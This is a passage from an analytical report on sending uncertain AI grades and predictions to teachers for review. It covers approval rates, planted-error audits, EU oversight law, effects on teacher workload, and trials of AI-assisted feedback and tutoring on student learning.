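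Showing tutors only the AI's label saved them less than a second per case, and written reasons added nearly four seconds. These times only partly support the usual argument for showing the AI's answer, which is that it speeds up review. A grade with a drafted comment might save more time, because the teacher has less to write.

Teachers can also catch their own mistakes by comparing their feedback with an AI's. When the economics teaching assistants did this, they realised that they had missed students' mistakes or evidence that an answer met the rubric. They had already finished their own feedback, which is a reason to show the AI's view second. Four of the five said they wanted to make a judgment before reading the suggestions. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a field experiment that used this order, in which teaching assistants received a draft of written feedback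 only after they had finished grading.

A review queue could let the teacher enter a grade first and then show her the AI's if the two differ. This would give up little of the time that routing saves, since most of it comes from answers she never opens. It would also give the school an independent grade to compare with the AI's. However, the reason shown for deferring an answer can still influence her grade. If it says "uncertain between 1 and 2 marks", she is less likely to give a 0. A message such as "check whether 'quicker' meets the second criterion" directs her to the doubtful point without suggesting a grade.

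If a school does show teachers the AI's grade, warning them that it makes mistakes may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which did not involve grading, 93% of people who were warned reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. These percentages don't show whether people caught most of the errors.

### What an approval rate shows

Agilix Labs sells BusyBee, a grading assistant that holds each suggested score and comment until a teacher approves it. The company's *Teacher acceptance of AI-suggested grades has grown from 48% to 63%* (2026) reports that the share of suggested grades teachers approved without edits rose from 48% to 63% over 12 months, across 3 million school submissions. The company presents the rise as a sign of growing trust.

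Trust may well have grown, but that doesn't show it was deserved. Here are three invented sets of 100 suggestions. Teachers sometimes edit a correct suggestion, for example to reword its comment.

| | Right suggestions | Of those, approved | Wrong suggestions | Of those, approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60 | 45 | 40 | 3 | 48% |
| Later, with better grades | 82 | 62 | 18 | 1 | 63% |
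| Later, with weaker checking | 60 | 45 | 40 | 18 | 63% |

The approval rate is the same in both later cases, but teachers approve 1 wrong suggestion in one and 18 in the other. A change in the mix of schools or assignments could also raise the rate even if the AI and the teachers stayed the same.

The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that the economics teaching assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments about whether an essay met the rubric and corrected the other 12%. The university takes the corrections as evidence that human oversight matters, and they do show that the assistants weren't approving everything. But the software displayed each judgment before the assistants made their own, so the 88% may include errors they accepted. The designers did leave the comment boxes empty by default to discourage overreliance.

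Reviewers' ratings of the AI's helpfulness are also not a reliable measure of whether they catch its errors. In the study of warnings, people who accepted biased advice more readily, and so made more errors, tended to rate the AI as more helpful.

When a system sends its uncertain grades to a teacher, a high approval rate can be a bad sign. If 12 of 30 deferred grades are wrong, a teacher who makes no mistakes approves the other 18, or 60%. If a teacher approves 95% of deferred grades, either she is missing errors or the system is sending her grades that didn't need review.

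Planting known errors in the queue can show whether the AI's grades have improved or teachers' checking has weakened. The school takes answers whose correct grades are settled, attaches a wrong AI grade to each and mixes them with the ordinary entries. If it planted 40, teachers who check as they did at launch would catch about 37, while those in the "weaker checking" row would catch about 22. A teacher who reviews 20 entries a day would receive 40 planted errors in eight school weeks if the school planted one a day.

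Planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or teachers will catch them too easily. Goulas and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade their exercises and checked that the errors they had invented resembled its mistakes. A school should plant both harsh and lenient errors, and include some correct grades to see whether teachers change those. It should also tell teachers that it plants grades, and replace every planted grade before a student can see it. If the queue hides the AI's grade, the school only needs to add answers whose grades are already settled and compare the teacher's grades with those.

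Unlike a random audit, which estimates how many errors the AI makes, planted errors measure how many the teacher catches.

### Owning a grade

An engineering teacher's account suggests that review does more than catch errors. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, Swanson (2026) describes writing his own grading software after returning from two days of field trips to about 450 ungraded assignments. One feature could send an AI grade and comment to a student before Swanson had seen either. A student later told him about being motivated to redo an assignment by an encouraging comment that Swanson had neither written nor read.

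The comment was accurate, but it troubled him that the student had received it as a teacher's judgment when no teacher had made one. He removed the feature in April 2026 and now reviews every draft before it goes out. For him, review means checking the work against the rubric and taking responsibility for the result, not just glancing at a score and approving it. A teacher who takes responsibility for a grade can explain it to the student, and will regrade the work by hand if the student contests it.

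A routed system returns its confident grades much as Swanson's old feature did. A school that accepts this could at least label each of those grades as AI-graded, rather than present it as the teacher's, and tell students how to challenge it. Swanson finds that students are much more willing to tell him the AI is wrong than to tell him he is. They have pointed out marks they lost because a screenshot cut off part of a page or the writing was too faint for the software to read.

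He still sees the AI's grade first under his new arrangement. He doesn't report how often he changes it, so readers can learn from his account what careful review involves, but not how many errors it catches.

### What the law asks of human review

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI in education as high-risk. One is evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning, so the category covers graders and probably many systems that choose the next question. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027.

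Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

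Article 14 requires people to confirm each result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, so it doesn't require someone to look at every grade. A grader that sends only its uncertain cases to teachers could plausibly comply if teachers can open and reverse any grade, including the confident ones, and if the school monitors the grades that nobody reviews. A teacher who could see only the deferred cases would have little oversight of the rest.

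Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws, with safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. According to the regulation's preamble, such decisions should not concern a child.

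A weekly quiz grade would rarely have effects that serious, but an exam grade that decides a university place probably would. For such an exam, it matters how reviews are spread across students. At 80% coverage, if deferrals fell at random in the class of 30, about 10 students would have all five of their answers graded without any review. Reviewing 30 answers from other students would not involve a human in the decisions about those 10.

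Having a teacher sign the final results might not count as meaningful human involvement. European regulators say in their guidance that such involvement must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The case did not concern schools, but by analogy an AI grade might count as the decision if the teacher who signs it relies heavily on it.

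The safest arrangement for a high-stakes exam in the EU is therefore to have a person judge every student's work and use routing only to decide which answers get a second look. Schools elsewhere may face similar limits. Swanson notes that under New York City's guidance for public schools, AI must not replace educators' decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with grades that take effect without a teacher seeing them.

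## What routing does to teacher workload

Careful review takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to route predictions. Whether a school saves time depends on what its teachers did before, how long the deferred cases take and what counts as workload.

### Four kinds of workload

"Workload" can mean the minutes a task takes, the total hours a teacher works, the mental effort of the work, or how often something interrupts her. Routing can lower one of these and raise another.

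A teacher who grades 150 answers in one sitting on Sunday, at 30 seconds each, spends 75 minutes. If an AI system grades 120 of them and defers the other 30 to her, and each deferred answer takes her 45 seconds, her grading time falls to 22.5 minutes. Her total working hours stay the same if the school fills the freed time with a meeting. Her effort per minute probably rises, because only the doubtful answers are left. If the system sends her each deferred answer as soon as a student submits it, it may also interrupt her 30 times during the week.

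Saving a lot of time on one task can make little difference to a teacher's working week. If she works 50 hours, 5 of them on grading, and routing cuts her grading time by 30%, she saves an hour and a half, or 3% of the week. The same is true in radiology. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that letting AI replace one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram in Norway would halve the time spent on screen-reading. The effect on radiologists' overall workload would be only low to moderate, because screen-reading is quick and they have many other duties.

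Researchers have measured teachers' time far more often than their effort or interruptions. Marshall and Pressley (2026) argue that whether AI saves teachers time is the wrong question. They describe a school day with too little support for the hardest parts of the work, but routing takes away the easiest parts.

### Work removed and work added

Teachers already grade answers, so each grade that takes effect without review can save them some work. Before the software arrived, however, the teacher probably gave all 30 students the same worksheet instead of making 150 separate choices about each student's next question. Every choice the system defers to her is therefore new work.

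With a deferral rate of 20%, a 50-minute lesson would bring the teacher 30 deferred predictions, or one every 100 seconds. At 20 seconds each, they would take up 10 minutes of the lesson. She could review them afterwards, but by then the students will have answered the questions. A lower deferral rate would reduce this extra work but would never save her time overall, so the school has to justify the work by what students learn. A partial exception is a teacher who already reads through quiz results every evening to find students in trouble, since she might be able to stop doing that.

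Optional written comments on homework fall between the two cases. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* reports a field experiment in which 11 teaching assistants on a university machine-learning course graded each answer and then decided whether to add a comment. For a random half of 2,828 submissions, the software offered them an AI draft. The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points and added an average of 10.55 seconds per submission to the comment stage (margin of error about 8 seconds). That comes to about four hours over the 1,410 submissions with a draft.

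The researchers found no clear difference in how long assistants spent on a comment once they had decided to write one. So the extra time may come mostly from comments the assistants would not otherwise have written, though they also mentioned proofreading and rewording the drafts. Students received more feedback as a result, and in 3.9% of cases the assistants said the draft would have led them to lower the grade.

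### The break-even condition

For grading, a school can work out whether routing saves time. Let $d$ be the share of answers that the system defers, and $k$ the time a deferred answer takes compared with the old average. Let $a$ be the time spent auditing accepted grades and $s$ the time spent on set-up, both as shares of the old total. Routing saves time when

$$dk + a + s < 1$$

In the Sunday example, $d$ is 20% and $k$ is 1.5, so deferred answers take 30% of the old time. Auditing 12 accepted grades at the old speed adds 8%. If set-up takes half an hour and serves ten assignments, it adds 3 minutes to each, or 4%. In total, the teacher spends 42% of the old time, or about 32 minutes instead of 75.

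A system that defers more answers to teachers saves them much less time. Raikote and colleagues' grader deferred between 35% and 65% of answers. The table shows how much of the original grading time teachers would still spend, not counting audits or set-up.

| Share deferred | Deferred answers take the average time | 1.5 times as long | Twice as long | Break-even $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 5.00 |
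| 35% | 35% | 52.5% | 70% | 2.86 |
| 65% | 65% | 97.5% | 130% | 1.54 |

If the system defers 65% of answers to the teacher and each takes 1.5 times as long to grade as before, grading still takes 97.5% of the original 75 minutes. The teacher saves less than two minutes, which is enough to audit three grades but leaves no time for set-up.

Hard answers alone could not push the teacher's total grading time past 100% of what it was before routing, because she was already grading them. For 65% of the answers to have taken 97.5% of her time before routing, she would have had to grade each of the others in about two seconds. More plausibly, the deferred answers always took somewhat longer, say 1.2 times the average, and the queue adds another quarter to that time by breaking up runs of similar answers and giving her an AI grade or an explanation to read. A school can reduce the time the queue adds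 through its design, for instance by grouping answers to the same question.

Setting up the system can also use up the saving. Under Li and colleagues' cautious policy, the saving was only 25% after counting the answers that experts graded to build and test the system. That figure assumes that deferred answers take the average time to grade. If they took 1.5 times as long, the saving would fall to about 2%.

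Measured set-up times are hard to find. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess? (2026)* describes an 87-student engineering course that introduced automated grading along with new lectures, labs and assessments. The first deployment took substantial extra work, much of it by one coordinator, but nobody formally tracked the coordinator's time. Even if a school meets the break-even condition overall, one person could end up with more work than before.

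### Whether deferred answers take longer

Answers routed to teachers probably take longer than average to grade, since many are only partly correct. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence (2025)* recommends that instructors accept the AI's full-credit grades on high-stakes exams and keep most human grading for partly correct or ambiguous answers. A teacher can often recognise a perfect solution at a glance, but in a partly correct one she has to find the mistake, check whether later steps depend on it and decide how many marks to deduct.

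The closest measurement comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied a German programme in which an AI system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these, taking 39 seconds on average, compared with 67 seconds for the rest. The untagged examinations therefore took about 1.3 times the implied overall average of 51 seconds. Skipping the tagged examinations would have saved about 43% of reading time, even though they made up 57% of the total. Some of the difference in reading time may be because radiologists read faster after seeing the tag.

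If deferred answers took teachers 1.3 times as long to grade as the average answer, deferring 65% of answers would leave about 85% of the original grading time. But that ratio comes from radiologists judging images, and nobody knows whether it would be similar for teachers grading student answers.

Flagged cases can be quick to review. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 12.4% of cases for an additional human review. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. The senior readers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at the patient's earlier images. A teacher might likewise settle some deferred answers quickly because she recognises a phrase from her own lesson. In the screening study, the reviews still increased the overall workload by about 6% because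 they were added to the usual readings.

### Studies that timed graders

No study found so far isolates the effect of routing on teachers' time. The timed studies of grading all had people grade every answer, so they measure whether AI help speeds up the grading of each answer. Routing would save time mainly by giving teachers fewer answers to grade.

*Can AI assistance aid in the grading of handwritten answer sheets?* (Sil, Chaudhuri and Raman, 2024) reports the time that 17 graders spent on 468 submissions from five real exams. On half of the answer sheets, software tried to highlight keywords that the instructor had chosen. Graders took 31% less time per answer with highlighting (34% less for short answers and 23% less for long ones). On one exam, highlighting saved no time on three of the ten questions. One of these asked for pseudocode, and another required graders to follow the whole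 explanation.

The 31% may be too high, because the comparison left out answers where the software had tried to highlight keywords and found none. Those answers may have been messier or further from what the instructor expected, and so slower to grade. Practice may also have helped if graders marked the highlighted half after the other half. The result is still a reason to be careful about adding the savings from highlighting to those from routing, because highlighting works best on answers that contain the expected words, and a routing system would probably have removed many of those already.

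*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports a trial in which eleven teaching assistants used AI suggestions to grade one economics assignment and a matching system without AI to grade another, in random order. The software logged the time between an assistant's first and last action on each essay. Grading time didn't fall with AI, but the assistants wrote more feedback.

Both this trial and the machine-learning experiment found more feedback but no time savings. Each had only 11 assistants, all at universities. Neither let the AI finish any case alone, so they are better evidence about AI drafts when people review every one than about routing.

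### Savings that nobody timed

Some of the largest savings come from companies' own calculations. Pensieve sells a grader that rates its confidence in each grade as high, medium or low, and instructors can choose to review only the less confident grades. *Pensieve Grader* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), written by the company's staff, states that the tool reduces grading time by an average of 65%. The staff estimated this with a formula that multiplies the average grading time by the number of answers the AI did not grade correctly with high confidence.

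The formula assumes that deferred answers take no longer than average to grade and that set-up takes no time, although instructors correct sample grades to calibrate the system. It also includes time for checking only the high-confidence grades that are wrong, about 5% of the high-confidence total, but instructors can't identify those without checking the others too.

The 65% saving implies that the system defers about 32% of answers. If each deferred answer took 1.5 times as long as the average answer, the saving would fall to about 49%. That would still be large, but it depends on a deferral rate well below 65%, the top of Raikote and colleagues' range.

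*Edhivo (2026)* reports that its platform halves the time needed to grade open-ended answers from 30 students, from 150 minutes to 75. These figures are based on assumed times of 5 minutes per student to grade by hand and 2.5 minutes to audit the AI's grade, not on measurements from the classroom pilot. Checking can take much longer. In the economics trial, an expert spent more than 13 hours independently judging 60 essays on 35 rubric items each, or about 13 minutes per essay.

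AssessPrep, another vendor, surveyed 93 international schools in 2025. According to Business News This Week, 78% of teachers using its AI grading said it saved them more than 30 minutes per assessment. These savings are customers' own estimates, and teachers on this platform review and approve every grade, not only uncertain ones.

### A randomised trial of lesson planning

The strongest evidence that AI can save schoolteachers time comes from lesson planning, not grading. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, ran a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in 68 English schools. They asked teachers in some schools to use ChatGPT, with a guide, to prepare lessons for Years 7 and 8, and asked the others not to use generative AI for those lessons. In weeks six to ten, the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week on this preparation, 31% less than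 the other group's 81.5 minutes.

A panel that didn't know how teachers had made the lesson resources found no difference in quality, though it saw only a limited sample. The Education Endowment Foundation, which helped fund the trial, gives the time result a high security rating in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*. But teachers reported the times themselves in a weekly online diary, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*. They also knew which group they were in, which may have affected the times they reported.

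*AI – help or hindrance?* (Poet, 2025) reports that the teachers, who could choose when to use the tool, used it for only about a third of the lessons, usually for one or two elements such as a quiz. A teacher with a review queue has less choice, because she can't leave the deferred answers ungraded. Poet also reports that teachers who were less confident in the subject saved more time, but cautions that checking the AI's output may take them longer. The same may be true of grading, where a teacher outside her subject would have to check the doubtful answers most carefully.

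### What teachers report

In the most recent large survey, YouGov polled 1,033 UK teachers about AI in June 2026 on behalf of BETT, an education technology exhibition. *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026) reported the results in August. Eight in ten teachers used AI for work. Their answers about its effects were as follows.

| Among teachers who use AI | Less | Same | More |
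|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Hours worked | 35% | 55% | 4% |

At least 16% of these teachers therefore felt that their workload had eased even though they did not work fewer hours. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, points out that one question measures how the week felt and the other measures the hours worked. A teacher who writes a letter to parents with less effort can truthfully report a lighter workload and the same hours.

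Opinions also seem to have become more varied over the past year. In the 2025 survey, 34% reported a lighter workload and only 3% a heavier one, according to Government Technology's *Over 40 per cent of teachers feel like 'cheats' using AI*. Teachers who have started using AI since then may get different results than the early enthusiasts did.

These answers contain little about grading. Kenney reports that 76% of the AI users made lesson resources with it, while only 8%, or about 66 people in this sample, used it to mark or grade. The published figures don't show whether they saved time. The teaching union NEU's *State of education* also found that 76% of teachers used AI for work, but only 7% used it for marking.

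US teachers also report modest savings. In an NPR/Ipsos survey of 545 teachers, most of those who used AI for work said it saved time, but 63% put the saving at two hours a week or less (TPR, *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, 2026). The saving depends heavily on checking. In the same report, a biology teacher in California said AI cut the writing of multiple-choice questions from more than an hour to five minutes, while a maths teacher near Chicago said finding the mistakes in AI-written questions took so much effort that she might as well write them herself.

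Up Learn's *AI isn't saving teachers time* (2026) is more pessimistic. Of the 248 teachers surveyed, 56% said AI might not save them any time because of the checking involved. The question was about what might happen, so the result doesn't support the headline. The teachers came from Up Learn's own contacts, and the company sells learning materials that it presents as more trustworthy than general AI tools.

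All of these surveys rely on teachers' impressions, and few people could say how many minutes a task last week would have taken them without AI. The sponsors of two of the surveys also have a commercial interest in the answers. Bett exists to promote education technology and ran its survey with the computer maker Lenovo, according to its *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026). Its results are partly unflattering, which makes them more believable.

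### Where the saved time goes

Karan Gupta, a co-founder of AssessPrep, says teachers could spend the saved time on feedback, planning or a student who needs more attention. He has a product to sell, but the English trial offers some support for his claim. Teachers in the trial said they typically used the time for other planning or teaching tasks, or to reduce their overall workload.

Others expect checking and new duties to absorb the time AI saves. In *Why every school needs a human intelligence strategy*, Jenavs, who runs the school survey company Edurio, argues that AI makes it easier to start projects, draft policies and generate reports, so the list of things to do keeps growing. Duncan Verry, a director at BETT, interprets BETT's survey similarly, saying that AI saves teachers time on particular jobs but something else fills that time.

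The finding that 55% of AI users work the same hours doesn't show how they used any time AI saved. One teacher may have spent a saved hour helping a student with fractions and another correcting AI-written worksheets, but both would give the same survey answer. Lawmakers in Singapore have asked the more useful question of whether time saved through technology goes to planning, contact with students or rest. A survey could measure this only if teachers recorded what they did with the time.

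The evidence on whether AI reduces teachers' workload is mixed. AI can shorten tasks, at least in planning, and about a third of the UK teachers who use it report working fewer hours. Most don't, and when teaching assistants got help with writing feedback, they wrote more of it. Workload also depends on how each school uses the time saved. If routing saves a department 20 hours of grading a term, the head can cancel a meeting or use the hours to justify an extra test, which would produce more deferred answers for teachers to review.

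England may soon have better data. The Department for Education will judge its £23 million testbed for education technology partly on teacher workload, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. To measure how routing affects workload, a trial would have to assign classes at random to routing or ordinary grading. It would also have to log the time teachers spend on deferred answers, audits and set-up, as well as their total hours, since other work could take up the time saved on grading.

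One advantage of routing over AI drafts is that it can remove whole answers from the teacher's workload. In the machine-learning course, the teaching assistants used drafts in 60% of their comments on the first assignment and 34% on the last. One said she had stopped reading the drafts by the end of term, when she just had to get the grading done. Another suggested letting the AI grade half of the questions automatically as an incentive to keep going.

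## Whether routing improves student learning

A school might accept routing that saves no time if its students learned more. That would take five things:

1. The system defers predictions that are wrong.
2. The teacher corrects them in time.
3. The correction changes what the student does next or what someone tells her.
4. That change helps her learn.
5. The teacher could not have done more good with the same time.

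The first two only partly hold, because some errors never reach the teacher and teachers miss some of those that do. Evidence on the other three is indirect. Mitton and colleagues have not tested their method in a classroom, and the closest trials did not use an AI's uncertainty to choose cases for a teacher.

### From a corrected grade to a different lesson

Suppose the AI gives 0 marks to the answer "The spoon steals the warmth from your fingers quicker", and the teacher changes the grade to 2. The correction spares the student an unnecessary lesson if the software was about to make her repeat the topic. But if the whole class is starting magnets the next day regardless, it changes only her recorded grade.

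Correcting a prediction may also have no effect on a student's learning. If a recommender picks the same fractions question for every student with an estimated 40% to 70% chance of success, a student whose estimate is raised from 45% to 65% still gets the same question.

Some of the benefit is lost at each step. In the class of 30, 12 of the 18 wrong grades reach the teacher. Suppose she corrects 9 of them, 6 before the class leaves the topic, and 2 of those 6 corrections change what a student does next. If those two students each score 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test of the topic, the class average rises by only 0.02 standard deviations. The other corrections still make the grades fairer, which is useful even if nobody learns more.

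### Human graders in Brazil

The largest related experiment tested whether human graders made automated essay feedback more effective. *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom* (Ferman, Lima and Riva, 2020) studied 178 public schools and about 19,000 final-year students in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The students were preparing for the essay in ENEM, a national exam that universities use for admission. The essay requires students to argue a position on a social problem and propose a policy to address it.

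In 2019, the researchers randomly assigned the schools to three groups. In two of the groups, students could write five practice essays on an online platform. As soon as a student submitted an essay, the software flagged features such as spelling mistakes and informal language, and rated it on a five-level scale.

- In 55 schools, the AI did all the grading. Students immediately saw a predicted score and comments that the software picked from a database to match it.
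- In another 55 schools, the platform withheld the predicted score. A hired grader, who didn't see it either, scored the essay and added comments. Students could read these about three working days later.
- The remaining 68 schools did not get the platform.

Both versions raised scores on the exam essay by almost the same amount. The table shows the gains in standard deviations, compared with schools that didn't have the platform.

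| Part of the score | AI alone | AI and human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Grammar and structure | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Ideas and argument | 0.061 | 0.042 |
| Policy proposal | 0.143 | 0.161 |

A gain of 0.095 standard deviations would move the median student to about the 54th percentile. Ferman and colleagues calculate that it closes 9% of the gap in essay scores between public and private schools. They found no clear difference between the two versions on any part of the essay, even on ideas and argument, where they had expected human graders to help most. Neither version had a detectable effect on narrative writing or other subjects.

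The students did value the human feedback. In schools without the platform, 44% of students called the comments on their essays very useful. That share was 6 percentage points higher with human graders, but only about 1 point higher with AI alone.

One possible reason that better-liked feedback did not produce better essays is that students with either version of the platform practised more. They wrote 1.4 to 1.6 more practice essays during the year than students without the platform, who wrote 4.9. If practice produced most of the gain, it mattered little who graded the essays.

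Many students also never saw the human grade. Of the students who submitted the first essay, 70% came back to see their human grade, but by the last essay only half did. A school that sends doubtful grades to a teacher could have the same problem, since the correction may arrive after a student has stopped checking.

The students' own teachers may have made up for what the AI lacked. In both treated groups, students discussed about 35% more graded essays individually with their teachers. Ferman and colleagues think this helps explain why the AI alone did as well, but they can't tell from their design whether it would have worked without the teachers' help.

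### What the graders did for teachers' time

The hired graders may have eased the pressure on teachers. In schools without the platform, 23% of teachers said they had far too little time to teach writing, compared with 9% in schools with human graders. With AI alone, the share hardly changed. Teachers in schools with human graders also reported working 1.2 fewer hours at home each week (a 20% reduction), but this difference could be due to chance. Those teachers were also less likely to answer the survey, which could have distorted both results.

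*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that supported the trial, states that teachers moved working hours from routine tasks to individual help. The teachers' own reports of their hours show no clear shift. The better evidence is that students reported more discussions, which could have taken place within ordinary lessons.

The state later bought the AI-only version. J-PAL suggests that closer human review may still be worth its cost where teachers are less able to judge the AI's output. A trial in another Brazilian state, Ceará, would have followed 100,000 students into university and work, but it lost its funding when the US aid agency USAID closed in 2025.

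### How close this comes to routing

The Brazilian trial is relevant to routing because it compared AI feedback with and without added human judgement, and measured the result in an exam that mattered to students. It differs from routing to teachers mainly in that hired graders, rather than the students' own teachers, checked the essays, and they graded every essay, including those the AI had probably judged well.

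The second difference could hide a benefit. Suppose human feedback raises learning by 0.10 standard deviations for the fifth of students whose AI feedback was poor and does nothing for the rest, while waiting three days for it lowers every student's learning by 0.02. If teachers graded every essay by hand, the two effects would cancel out on average. Grading only the essays that got poor AI feedback would produce an average gain of 0.016, because everyone else would get feedback at once.

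These numbers are invented, and the trial's results fit equally well with human feedback that was no more effective than the AI's for any student. But the example shows that reviewing a few well-chosen cases could help even when a trial finds no gain from reviewing everything. Still, after such a finding, a school that wants to pay for reviews has the burden of showing that they help. The graders received 3.50 reais per essay, about 85 US cents at the time, so reviewing five essays from each student in a class of 30 would have cost about $128.

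### Tutors who checked every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes a much smaller trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a language model that Google trained for teaching. The trial covered seven weeks of mathematics lessons with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools.

When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive written hints about their mistakes and the other 74 to receive chat sessions. The platform randomly assigned each chat session to a human tutor or LearnLM. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. In the LearnLM sessions, a tutor read each message the model drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it.

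The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without changes, or 76.4% if drafts with only one or two characters changed are included. The table gives students' success rates afterwards, each with a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

| What the student then got right | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
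| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The last row gives the best test of learning, because students had no help with the new question. Students tutored by the checked AI did 5.5 percentage points better than those tutored by humans alone, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the checked AI was better at all. Both kinds of tutoring seem to have worked better than the written hints.

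The trial is encouraging evidence for full review, because the AI taught about as well as a qualified teacher alone, and possibly better, when that teacher reviewed its every message. However, the trial covered only one subject and measured only how students did on the questions they met immediately afterwards. It was also run by the companies that built the model and the platform. The same students switched between tutors and AI from session to session, so the trial can't show the effect of using either for months.

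The trial can't show what the checking contributed, because no student received LearnLM's messages unchecked. The checking added nothing to learning if the unchecked model would have done just as well, but the teachers were essential if it would have done much worse. Routing would fall somewhere between these two cases, and the trial provides evidence for neither.

### Which messages needed a teacher

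The tutors' edits give some idea of what a routing rule would have to detect. If a system could predict exactly which drafts tutors would change, it could send about three-quarters straight to students. The most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%, was the pace of the conversation, because LearnLM continued to ask questions after students had lost patience. One tutor described a child who already had the answer and just wanted to leave while the model kept asking deeper questions. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, for example by greeting a student the tutor had helped before.

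A confidence score for the mathematics would miss most of these cases, because the score may be high for a next step such as dividing both sides by 3 even when the student is frustrated and wants to stop. To send such messages to a teacher, the system would need to detect signs of frustration, such as one-word replies.

Factual errors were much rarer. The researchers report five, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. However, they looked for errors only among the messages that tutors had changed, so the count excludes any mistakes that tutors approved. If there were no others, tutors would have read more than 700 messages per error.

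Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from the drafts. One began asking students what made them choose an answer instead of trying to identify the misconception herself. A teacher who receives only uncertain drafts would have fewer good ones to learn from, so routing could lose a benefit of full review beyond correcting errors.

### Glasses that direct a teacher's attention

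Two studies of alerts help show what teachers do after software flags a student. In the first, teachers wore Lumilo, smart glasses that display a symbol above each student's head while the class works with tutoring software. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes a red question mark that appears when a student seems unlikely to master a skill without help beyond the software. *The TA Framework* (2020) gives the example of a student whom the software has tried and failed to help.

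This is close to routing, but it is still an alert because the software keeps teaching the student whether or not the teacher comes.

Holstein and Aleven report an experiment with 343 middle-school students in 18 classrooms, taught by eight teachers. Students took tests on solving equations before and after two lessons with the software. The researchers randomly assigned each classroom to no glasses, glasses that let the teacher view any student's screen, or the full version with symbols and details of each student's errors.

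Students learned more when their teacher had the full version than with either of the other arrangements. The comparison with the simpler glasses matters because students may work harder when they know a teacher can see their screens. According to the education magazine Tes, students were less likely to game the software even with the simpler glasses, and the researchers thought being watched might have motivated them. The full version also led teachers to spend more of their time on students with lower starting scores, and it narrowed the gap between those students and the others.

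During the pilot studies, teachers spent about 24 seconds on each visit, though they often returned to the same student. Many didn't explain any mathematics and asked something like "So what should you do next?" In one case, the glasses indicated that a seventh grader might be off task. The teacher knew that this was unusual for the student, asked how they were feeling and learned that the reason was a recent break-up.

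With eight teachers and two lessons, the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts. The designers had refined the glasses through four pilots with 14 teachers, checking each time whether attention went where it was needed. A school may benefit less from a dashboard that hasn't been tested and refined this way.

### Wisconsin's early warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted whether middle-school students would finish high school on time. It ran from 2012 to 2023 and used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school size. Staff could log on to see each student's score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

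*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that risk labels predicted on-time graduation among about 215,000 students whose later results were known. Almost 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and under 70% of those labeled high risk.

To estimate whether a label helped, the researchers used regression discontinuity, which here meant comparing students just above and just below the cutoff for the label. These students are nearly identical, so any difference in their graduation rates should come from the label.

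| Change in label | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| From moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both estimates suggest a benefit, but both are also consistent with no effect. They do not show that the system failed. A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method also measures only the effect of a label on students near a cutoff. If a counsellor read the scores and helped students on both sides equally, this comparison would miss any benefit from that help.

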